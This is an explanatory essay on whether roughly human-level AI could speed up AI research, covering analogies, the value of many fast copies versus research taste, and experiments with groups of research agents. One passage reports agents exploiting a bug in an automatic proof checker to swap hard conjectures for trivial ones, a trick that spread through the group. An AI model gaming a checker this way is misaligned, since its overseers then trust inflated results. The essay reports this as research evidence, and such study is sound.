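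The best reply is Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but Vinding thinks our ability to learn language, learn from one another and cooperate mattered most. These abilities gave people symbolic language and technology that each generation can build on, both of which chimpanzees lack entirely. He calls these steps "zero-to-one" differences and argues that they can't be repeated. People who already have physics can improve it, but they can't go from no physics to physics again. The steps also took thousands of years of culture. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but no one had developed any for them to learn.

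Vinding is right that better brains alone didn't produce rockets, but they were necessary, since culture hasn't enabled chimpanzees to do physics. He is also too confident that no step comparable to language can happen again. A chimpanzee couldn't have foreseen language, and there may be further steps that people can't foresee either. Copying a trained mind is one we can already describe, and it looks like another step from zero to one.

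In one popular picture of intelligence, a village idiot and Einstein are close together, far above chimpanzees and far below what AI could become. If this is right, an AI that reached the level of the average adult would soon reach that of the best researchers, so the difference between the two would hardly matter.

Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a beginner has a rating of about 300. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

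Chess programs took decades to go from novice to champion, which shows that AI can spend a long time inside the human range, although progress in Go later showed that it doesn't have to. Chess ratings are weaker evidence. Perfect chess is probably a draw, so ratings can't rise much once players rarely make mistakes, and that ceiling may come from the rules of chess instead of any limit on intelligence.

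### AlphaGo Zero

Human Go players learn from stronger players and from a huge record of past games. Yudkowsky says that even the most talented person would lose to a professional of the lowest rank if they had to work out the whole art of Go alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from the record of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became far better than any human by playing against itself for three days, without using that record.

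This is Yudkowsky's strongest example against Chollet, because the AI did without the culture that every human expert needs. He asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't similarly overtake human knowledge of how to reason or do science.

Go is much easier to practise than science because every game ends quickly and with a clear winner. But Yudkowsky sees no sharp division between the problem that AlphaGo Zero solved and the more general problem that people solve. He points out that humanity also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since it had no aliens to learn from. This took thousands of years, though, and people had to get many of their answers from the physical world. Nobody can work out how a hidden coin has landed just by thinking, and some questions about neural networks are the same until someone trains the network.

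Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero did no AI research. Its success is a reason to expect fast progress on the parts of AI research that a computer can score automatically, such as making code run faster, but it is much weaker evidence that research taste will improve quickly.

### A programmer in a room for a hundred years

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang's analogy addresses the puzzle about ordinary ability more directly. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, 2021), he imagined running an AI as capable as the average human programmer at a hundred times normal speed for a year. He compared this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but a programming task, in a passage quoted by cowtrix in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*.

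Such a person could write a very large program, but Chiang doesn't think they could write an AI more intelligent than themselves, since this would take more than writing a lot of good code. He also points out that people can't make themselves more intelligent by thinking about it. Even someone with an IQ of 300 might have no idea how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350.

The analogy helps separate labour from insight. A century is enough time to finish a long job that somebody already knows how to do, but it may not be enough to come up with an idea that nobody else has had.

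But Chiang's room lacks things an AI programmer at a laboratory would have, such as chips to run experiments on, new papers to read and colleagues to ask. The AI might not need a great idea either. If Genewein and colleagues are right that small changes are important, a competent programmer could achieve a lot in a hundred years.

cowtrix, a pseudonymous blogger, makes a similar point about IQ. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might be unable to produce a student with an IQ of 350 but able to produce one with an IQ of 301, and fifty such steps would cover the distance. This fails if the steps shrink quickly, as they do in Walsh's example of halving gains.

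cowtrix's other objection is that people can't attach a second brain to their own, whereas an AI can use more computing power. This is a real difference, and much of AI's progress has come from it. But a company can buy more chips whether or not its AI is any good at research. It is a reason to expect AI to improve, not a reason to expect AI to do the improving.

### Can an AI read and edit itself?

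The comparison with people seems to fail because an AI is software. An AI with access to its own files could copy itself, change one part of the copy, and delete the copy if it turned out worse, which a person can't do with their brain. Chiang's observation that people can't think themselves smarter is therefore as weak an argument about AI as Walsh's observation about IQ.

The advantage is smaller than it sounds, though, because only part of an AI is readable. An AI that can program can read its training code, but the trained network consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. An AI wouldn't automatically understand its own network any better than people understand their own neurons.

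A human-level AI would probably do best to edit the training code and test each change, as human researchers do. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a month. If one change in 1,000 is an improvement and the AI picks changes at random, it will find one improvement every ten months on average. If its research taste is good enough that one pick in 20 succeeds, it will find five a month.

An AI that can copy and edit itself can use trial and error where a person could not, but that ability doesn't give it ideas about what to try.

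### Machines that make machines

Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but thinks it happens to human civilisation as a whole rather than to individuals. De Vries mostly agrees with this in *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang. Chollet makes the same claim and gives examples of systems that help themselves grow: better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, larger empires have more soldiers to conquer their neighbours, and richer investors have more money to invest. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that people can speed up any process of solving problems, but says that improving one part of a system usually makes another part the bottleneck, so there is no explosion.

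Machine tools are an example of such a loop. A lathe with an accurate screw can cut an even more accurate screw for the next lathe. Over many generations, engineers made tools far more precise than any human hand, but the added precision didn't make a lathe any better at designing lathes. The physical properties of materials limit how precise a tool can be, so the improvement couldn't go on forever, and it didn't set off explosive progress in the rest of technology.

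Machine tools far exceeded human precision before they came near their limits. We can't infer how far away a limit is from the fact that it exists. Yudkowsky calls the opposite assumption "bounded, therefore harmless". His example is a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

Chiang also discusses compilers, programs that translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run. If a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs than the old one, the new compiler can translate its own code and so make itself faster, which looks like a simple form of self-improvement.

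1. The old compiler translates the new compiler's code. The result produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler made it.
2. This new compiler translates its own code again. The result produces the same fast programs and also runs fast.
3. The fast version translates the code once more. It follows the same rules as before, so it produces an exact copy of itself.

The improvement stops after one round, and somebody has to write better code to get any further. An AI that could carry out every known technique perfectly but never thought of a new one would get stuck in the same way.

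cowtrix thinks that compilers are a good analogy for another reason. A compiler can contain hidden malicious instructions that it adds to every new compiler it translates, even though the code that people read looks harmless. Access to readable code therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the program they are running, and that includes an AI reading its own code.

Vinding extends the comparison with tools to the whole economy. He thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode really means asking whether the economy can. He accepts that the world economy has sometimes started to grow much faster, but says that recent trends give some reason to doubt that this will happen again. He also compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a useful number that depends on countless things, and says that nobody worries that GDP will explode as soon as it reaches a certain level.

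The weak point of this comparison is that the economy has never been able to manufacture researchers. Companies can buy more machines, but it takes decades to raise and educate a scientist. If AI could do the scientist's work, research labor would go from being one of the slowest inputs to expand to one of the fastest.

How much this would matter depends on whether researchers are holding progress back. Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky calls this "a startling assertion". He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, progress might be 50 times as fast, even though they would have to make do with smaller experiments. If a share s of the work can't be sped up at all, the overall gain is

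1 / (s + (1 − s)/1000).

For the gain to be 50-fold, waiting for experiments can take up only about 2% of the time. If it takes up 20%, the gain is only about fivefold. So Yudkowsky's number is optimistic, unless fast-thinking researchers could avoid nearly all of the waiting. But even a fivefold gain would be far from the "no significant bottleneck" that Chollet describes.

They also disagree about how fast self-improving systems have grown in the past. Chollet says scientific progress has been roughly linear, with no more progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous 50 years. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science and blames bureaucracy for its slow growth, but answers that the world economy has clearly grown exponentially. Barak thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries. Computer simulations help physicists,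 for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He expects the acceleration to continue mainly through better tools, without anyone having to simulate a population of geniuses.

In these examples, machines helped to make better machines for a long time, and went far beyond human ability, without runaway improvement. This is good evidence against the claim that every such loop leads to an explosion, but weaker evidence about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that improving one component may not improve a system's general ability to do research. Machine tools and Intel's chips improved the designers' equipment but not the designers, whereas an AI that was good at AI research could improve both.

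The table shows which of the three matters each analogy bears on, and what is left of it after the best reply.

| Analogy | What is left after the best reply | Individual skill | Collective skill | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single human brain | One human-level AI, alone and without tools, probably couldn't build a better AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kasparov against the world | People combine inefficiently, at least at chess | No | Yes | No |
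| Feral children | Human brains need culture, but AI gets much of it from training | Yes | Yes | No |
| A human brain in an octopus | A capable mind still needs experience of a new kind of work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chimpanzees and people | Better brains and accumulated culture can together bring enormous new abilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human chess ratings | AI can take decades to get from novice to expert | Yes | No | Yes |
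| AlphaGo Zero | AI can quickly overtake human knowledge where practice is cheap and results are clear | Yes | No | Yes |
| A programmer in a room | Extra time is a poor substitute for insight, but may be enough for many small gains | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine tools | Tools can far exceed human ability without runaway growth | No | No | Yes |
| Compilers | Self-improvement stops if nobody adds new ideas | Yes | No | Yes |
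| Science and the economy | Progress feeds on itself, but slow inputs hold it back | No | Yes | Yes |

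## Whether many fast copies can make up for ordinary skill

An AGI could be an unremarkable researcher and still speed up AI research, if its developer ran it fast and in large numbers. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses Nick Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The argument from copies is that a developer could run an AI of ordinary skill faster and in larger numbers by buying more computers, and that the added speed and numbers could achieve much of what greater intelligence would.

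### Copying a specialist

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that software has over brains, all of which grow as computers improve. Copies of an AI keep whatever it has learned on the job, and a developer can pause them when they have no work. Current language models can process several books in seconds. Identical copies can also pool their experience by averaging the changes that each copy's experience would make to the network, while people have to explain things to each other.

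Copying makes expertise much cheaper to multiply. If a laboratory wants 10,000 human experts in moving data between chips, somebody has to educate 10,000 people. With AI, the laboratory can train one specialist, perhaps on many lifetimes of simulated practice, and then pay only to run the copies. Current systems mostly don't use this advantage. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's AI "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions, and groups of them gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

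The number of copies could also grow faster than any human profession. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year. It could make the same increase within hours by taking computers away from other work. Genewein and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference.

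The calculation assumes each copy is as capable as a human researcher, so it doesn't cover copies of an AI that only matches the median adult.

The argument also assumes that the copies would run fast. In the forum discussion *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, one contributor imagines a colony of simulated human minds that share the same values, coordinate extraordinarily well and run many fast virtual laboratories. Another replies that this would be something like all of humanity with perfect coordination, rather than human-level AGI, and that for some decades computers might run a human-level mind fifty times slower than a brain. Such a long delay looks unlikely given how fast current language models run, but a developer might well build its first AGI before it could afford to run many copies quickly.

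### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh answers the argument from speed with an example adapted from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge: a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and doubts that a faster processor can replace them.

The dog example shows that speed can multiply an ability but can't create one. A human beginner at chess who had a month for each move, however, would play much better than usual, because they know the rules and could work through the possible replies on a board, discarding the moves that lose. Whether a human-level AI with ordinary skill would be more like the dog or the beginner depends on which part of AI research it is doing.

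Walsh's point about experience is stronger for some skills than for others. Sotala reviews evidence that practice produces expertise only where people get good feedback. He cites a 1992 comparison of professions in which chess masters, test pilots and physicists performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists performed badly despite their experience. A fast AI could therefore get years' worth of programming practice in days, but not years' worth of practice at choosing research projects, because feedback on those choices is slow.

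### Illustration 1: 10,000 weak researchers

A simple formula can show how quality, speed and numbers might trade off. Nobody has measured such a law, and the numbers are invented.

Output = quality × speed × N^0.5

N is the number of copies, and a human researcher working alone has a quality, speed and output of 1. The power of 0.5 means that four times as many copies produce only twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, each with a tenth of a researcher's quality. Their output is

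0.1 × 10 × 10,000^0.5 = 0.1 × 10 × 100 = 100.

The copies therefore produce as much as 100 researchers who work separately and lose nothing to coordination. If the researchers worked as one team, the formula would apply to them too, and it would take 10,000 of them to match the copies.

| Copies | Speed | Quality | Output, in lone researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
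| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1/50 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If a copy's work has zero quality, like a dog's attempt at chess, adding more copies produces nothing. If the quality is 0.001, it takes 10,000 fast copies to replace one person, which is probably not worth the cost of the electricity.

In this formula, ten times the speed is worth more than ten times the copies. That is reasonable when each step of the thinking depends on the one before, since ten copies can't work on the steps at the same time. But the formula gives too much weight to speed in AI research, where a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments.

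It also treats quality as one number, although in Shockley's model a single missing ability can reduce it to zero.

### When copies fail together

Coordination may be less of a problem for copies than for people. A group of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, and human organisations cope by adding layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI running a company could in effect talk to every employee, so it would need fewer layers. Copies also start with the same knowledge, so they have less to explain to one another.

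Genewein and colleagues say that human groups owe their collective intelligence to diversity as well as to parallel work. They consider it an open question how far copies of one model, being so similar, can get the benefits of diversity.

Suppose an AI solves 1% of a set of hard problems when it tries each one once. If every attempt at every problem has a 1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly solve any given problem. If the AI instead always solves the same 1% of the problems and never solves the rest, 1,000 attempts at each would solve no more problems than one attempt. Its score on a single attempt is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from that score whether buying more copies is worthwhile.

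Copies share blind spots, which makes them less useful for checking one another's work. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, three independent reviewers will all miss only 0.8% of them (0.2³), but three with identical blind spots will still miss 20%.

In practice, copies of a model are only partly redundant, because chance and their different tasks lead them to notice different things. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents that all used the same model and instructions. In one group, several agents approved a piece of code before another found a case in which it failed. The first agents then withdrew their approval, and the agent that had written the code fixed it.

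### Illustration 2: a thousand ideas and one judge

Generating ideas is only useful if somebody can find the good ones. Suppose copies of an AI propose 1,000 ideas for improving a training algorithm, and one is good. A judge, either a person or another AI, accepts the good idea but also 5% of the bad ones.

- Good ideas accepted: 1
- Bad ideas accepted: 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50
- Total accepted: about 51, of which about 2% are good

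The judge is quite useful, because the laboratory now has to test 51 ideas instead of 1,000 to find a good one. But if the laboratory can run only 100 tests a month, it will find about two good ideas a month, even if ten times as many copies send in ten times as many proposals, because the number of tests is now the constraint.

The laboratory would gain much more from better judgement. If the judge accepted only 0.5% of bad ideas, about one in six accepted ideas would be good, and 100 tests would find about 17 good ideas. If the judge stayed the same but one proposal in 100 was good, 100 tests would also find about 17. Research taste can improve either the judging or the proposals, so it still matters when ideas take almost no effort to produce.

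This example assumes that experiments always give the right answer. If the test also passed 5% of the bad ideas, the laboratory would keep two or three useless changes for every good one and would have to test again to tell them apart.

### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues describe a more general version of this difficulty, which they call the evaluation problem. For AI to keep improving AI, the methods for judging results have to expand as fast as the methods for producing them, and the judging methods also have to work on results that people can't check. Otherwise improvement may stall, or the systems may get worse at the job even as their test scores rise. They regard the evaluation problem as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

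More copies can make the problem worse, since agents that make more attempts also find more ways to cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others. This is worrying because proofs are among the easiest kinds of research to check automatically.

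Human judges are not an easy solution, because even experienced researchers disagree about which ideas are better. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from experienced AI safety researchers' choices between pairs of research proposals. It looked for cases where the researchers agreed, but still estimates that a human researcher would agree with the test's 92 answers only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers also reflect which proposal the researchers thought was better, not which one eventually worked.

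### How much is research taste worth?

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats research taste as a separate quantity that more programmers can't supply. Taste covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding speeds up experiments, while automating taste increases how much a project learns from each one.

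The model measures AI research ability against the differences between human researchers. An Automated Coder can replace a project's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's taste in research. A Superintelligent AI Researcher must exceed the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.

How much human researchers differ in taste therefore matters. By default, the model assumes that taste is log-normally distributed among researchers, and that an experiment chosen by a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. If the pattern continued far beyond the human range, a researcher three times as far above the median would choose experiments worth about 50 times as much as the median researcher's (3.7³). No such researcher has ever been observed,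 so this figure is a guess.

The model then calculates "research effort" by multiplying taste by the rate at which the project gets through experiments, which depends on coding and compute. Extra coders have diminishing returns, with a default exponent of about 0.5, similar to the one in Illustration 1. To make up for the 3.7-fold gap in taste, a project would need at least 14 times as many coders (3.7² ≈ 14), and in practice more, because they would also run short of compute.

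Other modellers convert ability into numbers of researchers in a similar way. Suppose that a small step up in ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and so does tripling the number of researchers. Ten such steps would make progress about 58 times as fast (1.5¹⁰), the same as having about 59,000 times as many researchers (3¹⁰). This is a sensible way to keep the arithmetic simple, but it doesn't show that 59,000 ordinary researchers could do whatever one extraordinary researcher can, because there may be ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have.

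According to the AI Futures Project, better taste could be enough by itself to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This happens in 38% of its simulations, but in the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The group says that only some of the model's values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It based its estimate of how fast AI's taste would improve on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, which may be a poor guide to taste.

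Leaving out research taste can make an AI sound more useful than it is. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its compute. That is an enormous amount of labour, but the definition doesn't require the AI to have good ideas about what to code. Two of the forecasters did expect the first such system to have at least as much taste as the median researcher at a leading laboratory.

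A LessWrong post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same computers. It quotes AI 2027's claim that without better choices of experiments, faster research would soon meet sharply diminishing returns. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, treats taste and engineering as one skill in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). That simplification can work for forecasting when AI will automate research, but because of it, METR doesn't use the model to forecast what happens afterwards. METR notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model implies.

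Pay is weak evidence that employers think the best researchers are worth far more than 3.7 ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates annual pay at around $50,000 for postdocs and over $30 million for a few stars, but it calls the idea that the stars are simply much better the "naive explanation" for the pay gap.

### What happens when researchers add more agents

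The largest recent experiment found clear gains from numbers, on a task that is easy to check. Zhan and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, asked groups of agents to rebuild complex software from scratch in six hours, without internet access, and measured what share of the tests the result passed. On the five hardest programs in a benchmark, the average was 19.31% for one agent, 20.68% for eight, 26.52% for 32 and 28.78% for 128. For one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, they went up to 1,024 agents:

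| Agents | Tests passed on pandoc |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.89% |
| 128 | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | 55.06% |

The last 896 agents added only about four percentage points, but this may understate their work because the remaining tests were probably harder. The time saved is easier to interpret. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, while eight agents needed until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which is roughly what we would expect if speed grew as the number of agents to the power of 0.4. The larger groups also used more computing in total, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test whether one agent with far more time would have caught up.

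Results are more mixed on tasks closer to AI research. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with a group of four working in parallel. The group did better on three of the four tasks, with a 21% higher average score on a programming-contest problem. It did no better on the task most like AI research, which was to improve the training of a small language model.

The same experiments suggest that extra attempts soon stop being independent. In the second half of the budget, the parallel agents' average best score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2%. Letting them communicate didn't prevent the slowdown, and in one test 30 more proposals from each agent improved the result by just 1.4%. On another task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their previous sessions finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. An agent that remembers all its earlier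 attempts may keep making small variations on them, so starting fresh may help more than trying again.

Organisation can help too. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave agents different research roles and let them share what they had learned. In all seven comparisons, their programs had 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those written by agents working independently. They also beat agents that shared what they had learned but had no special roles, by 1.3% to 33.9%. These results support Genewein and colleagues' suggestion that copies could gain from specialising, although some of the gains were tiny.

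But a larger team can also do worse. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the largest team was never the best, and on one task the two smallest teams did better than the usual team of nine. *AutoScientists* recommends using only as many agents as it takes to keep the available computers busy with experiments. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that letting an agent run several experiments at once could hurt its results, because it spent its time fixing problems with the parallel runs. On one task the results were close to random. These agents date from early 2026 at the latest, so newer ones may handle parallel work better.

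*CompoundingKernel* (2026) gives an example of too many agents for the equipment. With more than a thousand agent sessions running, about five requests were waiting for each graphics chip, yet the chips were busy only about 13% of the time. Each request reserved a chip while it did preparatory work that didn't need one. After the researchers moved this work elsewhere and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many candidate programs an hour on the same chips. They didn't vary the number of agents, so the effect of adding agents alone is unknown, but the queues suggest it would have been very small.

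If equipment is the constraint, adding agents and equipment together should work better. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot to test its own idea on, and the agents copied successful methods from one another. With more pairs of agents and robots, the agents found a successful method much sooner. This is good evidence for parallel research, but a laboratory repeating it has to buy a robot for every extra agent.

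### Where numbers are enough

Many fast copies can make up for ordinary skill when each attempt has a real chance of success, the results are easy to check, and the copies can work on separate parts of the problem. Kinds of AI research vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. Below are rough judgements about a competent but unexceptional AI engineer.

| Work | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Checking | Can copies work separately? |
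|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program run faster | Fairly high | Seconds or minutes | Yes |
| Improving the training of a small model | Low but not zero | Minutes or hours, with noisy results | Partly, if there are enough chips |
| Changing how a company trains its largest model | Low | Weeks, and a lot of compute | Hardly |
| Choosing a new research direction | Unknown | Months or years | Many can propose, but few can test |

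Extra copies help most with the kind of work in the first row, which is also what most experiments with agents have tested. Large gains on this work are good evidence that copies can take over much of the engineering in a laboratory. They are much weaker evidence about the work in the last row, where a few people with excellent taste might contribute more than any number of copies.

An AI as skilled as a typical AI engineer would probably be worth copying, since its chance of finding a small improvement is well above zero and small improvements add up. If the AI were only as skilled as the median adult, it would have almost no chance of writing a useful change to a training algorithm, and 10,000 copies would mostly fail. Its developer would do better to spend the money for running those copies on teaching one copy to do the work first.

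## How good current AI systems are at AI research

A laboratory can train an AI system for research from the start, without first giving it the general abilities of an ordinary adult. If this works before AI matches people at most other tasks, an intelligence explosion could begin without AGI, assuming one is possible.

### Research skill without breadth

AI does not have to reach the level of an ordinary adult before it reaches the level of a specialist. That order seems natural because people acquire breadth first. A child learns to talk, read and cook many years before learning to train a neural network.

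Suppose AGI requires a long list of skills, and AI research requires a shorter list that is part of the longer one. AI can do the research once it has mastered the last skill on the short list, and it becomes AGI once it has mastered the last skill on the long list. If T(s) is the year in which AI masters skill s, then

max T(s) over research skills ≤ max T(s) over all skills.

As a hypothetical example, AI might master programming in 2027, running experiments in 2028, research taste in 2031 and housework in 2040. It could then do AI research nine years before it was AGI. But AI is only certain to be able to do AI research by the time it is AGI if the definition of AGI requires every skill on the list. If the definition requires only most of them, AGI could come first.

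AI may not need all the skills that human researchers use. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably had a worse feel for the game than their opponents, and won by searching through far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best players later turned out to have a weakness that much weaker players could exploit, something like failing to keep track of the stones in a loop. They had reached that level without an ability that could reasonably have seemed necessary for it. An AI researcher with mediocre taste might similarly get by on reading everything and testing more ideas, as long as it had enough computers to test them on. So when an AI lacks some human ability, this counts against its research skill only if the research requires that ability.

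*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a mathematical model in which the point where progress begins to amplify itself is not tied to a particular level of capability. A system well short of AGI could therefore pass that point, and an AGI might not reach it.

AI is likely to become useful for AI research early because much of the work is writing code, a computer can check many of the results, and AI laboratories want the skill for their own use. But AI research may require more skills than it seems to. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, mentions a Google paper on a medical AI system that had 50 authors, of whom only eight to ten were experts in machine learning. An AI that replaced the whole team would need to know much more than machine learning.

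The same essay predicts that AI will master the engineering tasks in AI development gradually instead of all in one generation, and that complex, novel tasks will probably come last. Part of the reason is that weaknesses multiply, as in Shockley's model, and each extra layer of planning adds to the penalty until the project fails completely. A modest improvement in a model can therefore let it succeed at a task it used to fail while leaving it useless at a harder one. Progress since then has fit this prediction better than the idea that AI becomes able to do AI research all at once.

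### The messy part of the work

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has trained language models, doubts that excellent coding agents will easily become excellent researchers. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to the AI 2027 forecast, he argues that the research that matters most is messy. Researchers look through the data, build intuitions, and sometimes launch a large training run on little more than a hunch. AI agents could launch such runs too, but he thinks they wouldn't have the same reasons. In his view, rapid trial and error on a narrow metric makes a model a bit better, but it isn't what led anyone to train GPT-3 or to scale up the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1.

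Lambert particularly emphasizes data. When he and his colleagues trained the model Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached through step-by-step improvement. He also doubts that AI could supervise qualities as hard to measure as a model's manner with users. OpenAI got this wrong in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter people.

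The Tülu example supports his case less than it seems to. A laboratory that runs more experiments will make more lucky finds, as long as somebody measures the side effects. An agent that tried a thousand datasets and tested every model on mathematics might have made the same discovery without any intuition. GPT-4o is a better example, because an experiment can't reveal a side effect that nobody knows how to measure.

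His warning about test scores applies to much of the evidence below. Laboratories train their systems to do well on well-known tests, and they buy new training data that is almost identical to the test questions. A score that rises from near zero to over 20% within months may therefore reflect how hard a laboratory worked on that test. This matters a great deal when the test covers only the parts of research that are easy to score, but less when it closely resembles the job, because an AI that has practised real research tasks has learned something useful.

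Lambert also expects organisations to hold AI back. He thinks competition between companies drives progress more than technical skill does, and that laboratories short of computing power are unlikely to give AI agents billions of dollars' worth of it. That prediction depends on what managers decide, and could quickly prove wrong if the agents' ideas turned out to be better than the staff's.

A commenter on Interconnects who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely replied that AI 2027 already assumes much of this. In that forecast, getting from superhuman coders to superhuman researchers would take about five years of human research without AI help, and less with it. The largest speed-ups require AI that beats people at all of AI research, including messy data work. On this reading, the two sides mostly disagree about how far superhuman coding is from superhuman research, which a test that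 combines the two in one score can't settle.

### Tests of research skill

Most tests of AI research skill give an agent a measurable goal and score the result automatically. RE-Bench, an older example, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. MLE-Bench used 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and PaperBench tested whether agents could replicate published research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since beaten human experts on several tasks with a fixed score, including one that involves improving the training of GPT-2-sized language models. Such tests are objective and easy to repeat, but they leave out work that has no automatic score, such as deciding which hypotheses to consider or what evidence would answer a question.

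Some developers have submitted papers written by AI to scientific conferences. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a workshop at a leading AI conference, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major conference on language technology, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

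Acceptance is weak evidence because reviewing is erratic. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

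Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about how to control the personality traits of language models, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for graphics chips, and unrestricted internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

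Both papers failed, with the one on personality traits scoring 2 and the one on tables scoring 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

The study is independent of the AI companies and is the most direct published test of whether an agent can carry out a whole research project, but it covers only two questions. The markers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. But mild bias could hardly explain marks this low, especially since the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced much the same failures, so a fault in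 one company's model or software probably doesn't explain them.

### Engineering

The agents in this study did all of the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to outside reviewing tools and collected the comments by email. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, an agent found and fixed the problem. People had to repair one bug in the agent software, but the agents got past every other technical obstacle. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

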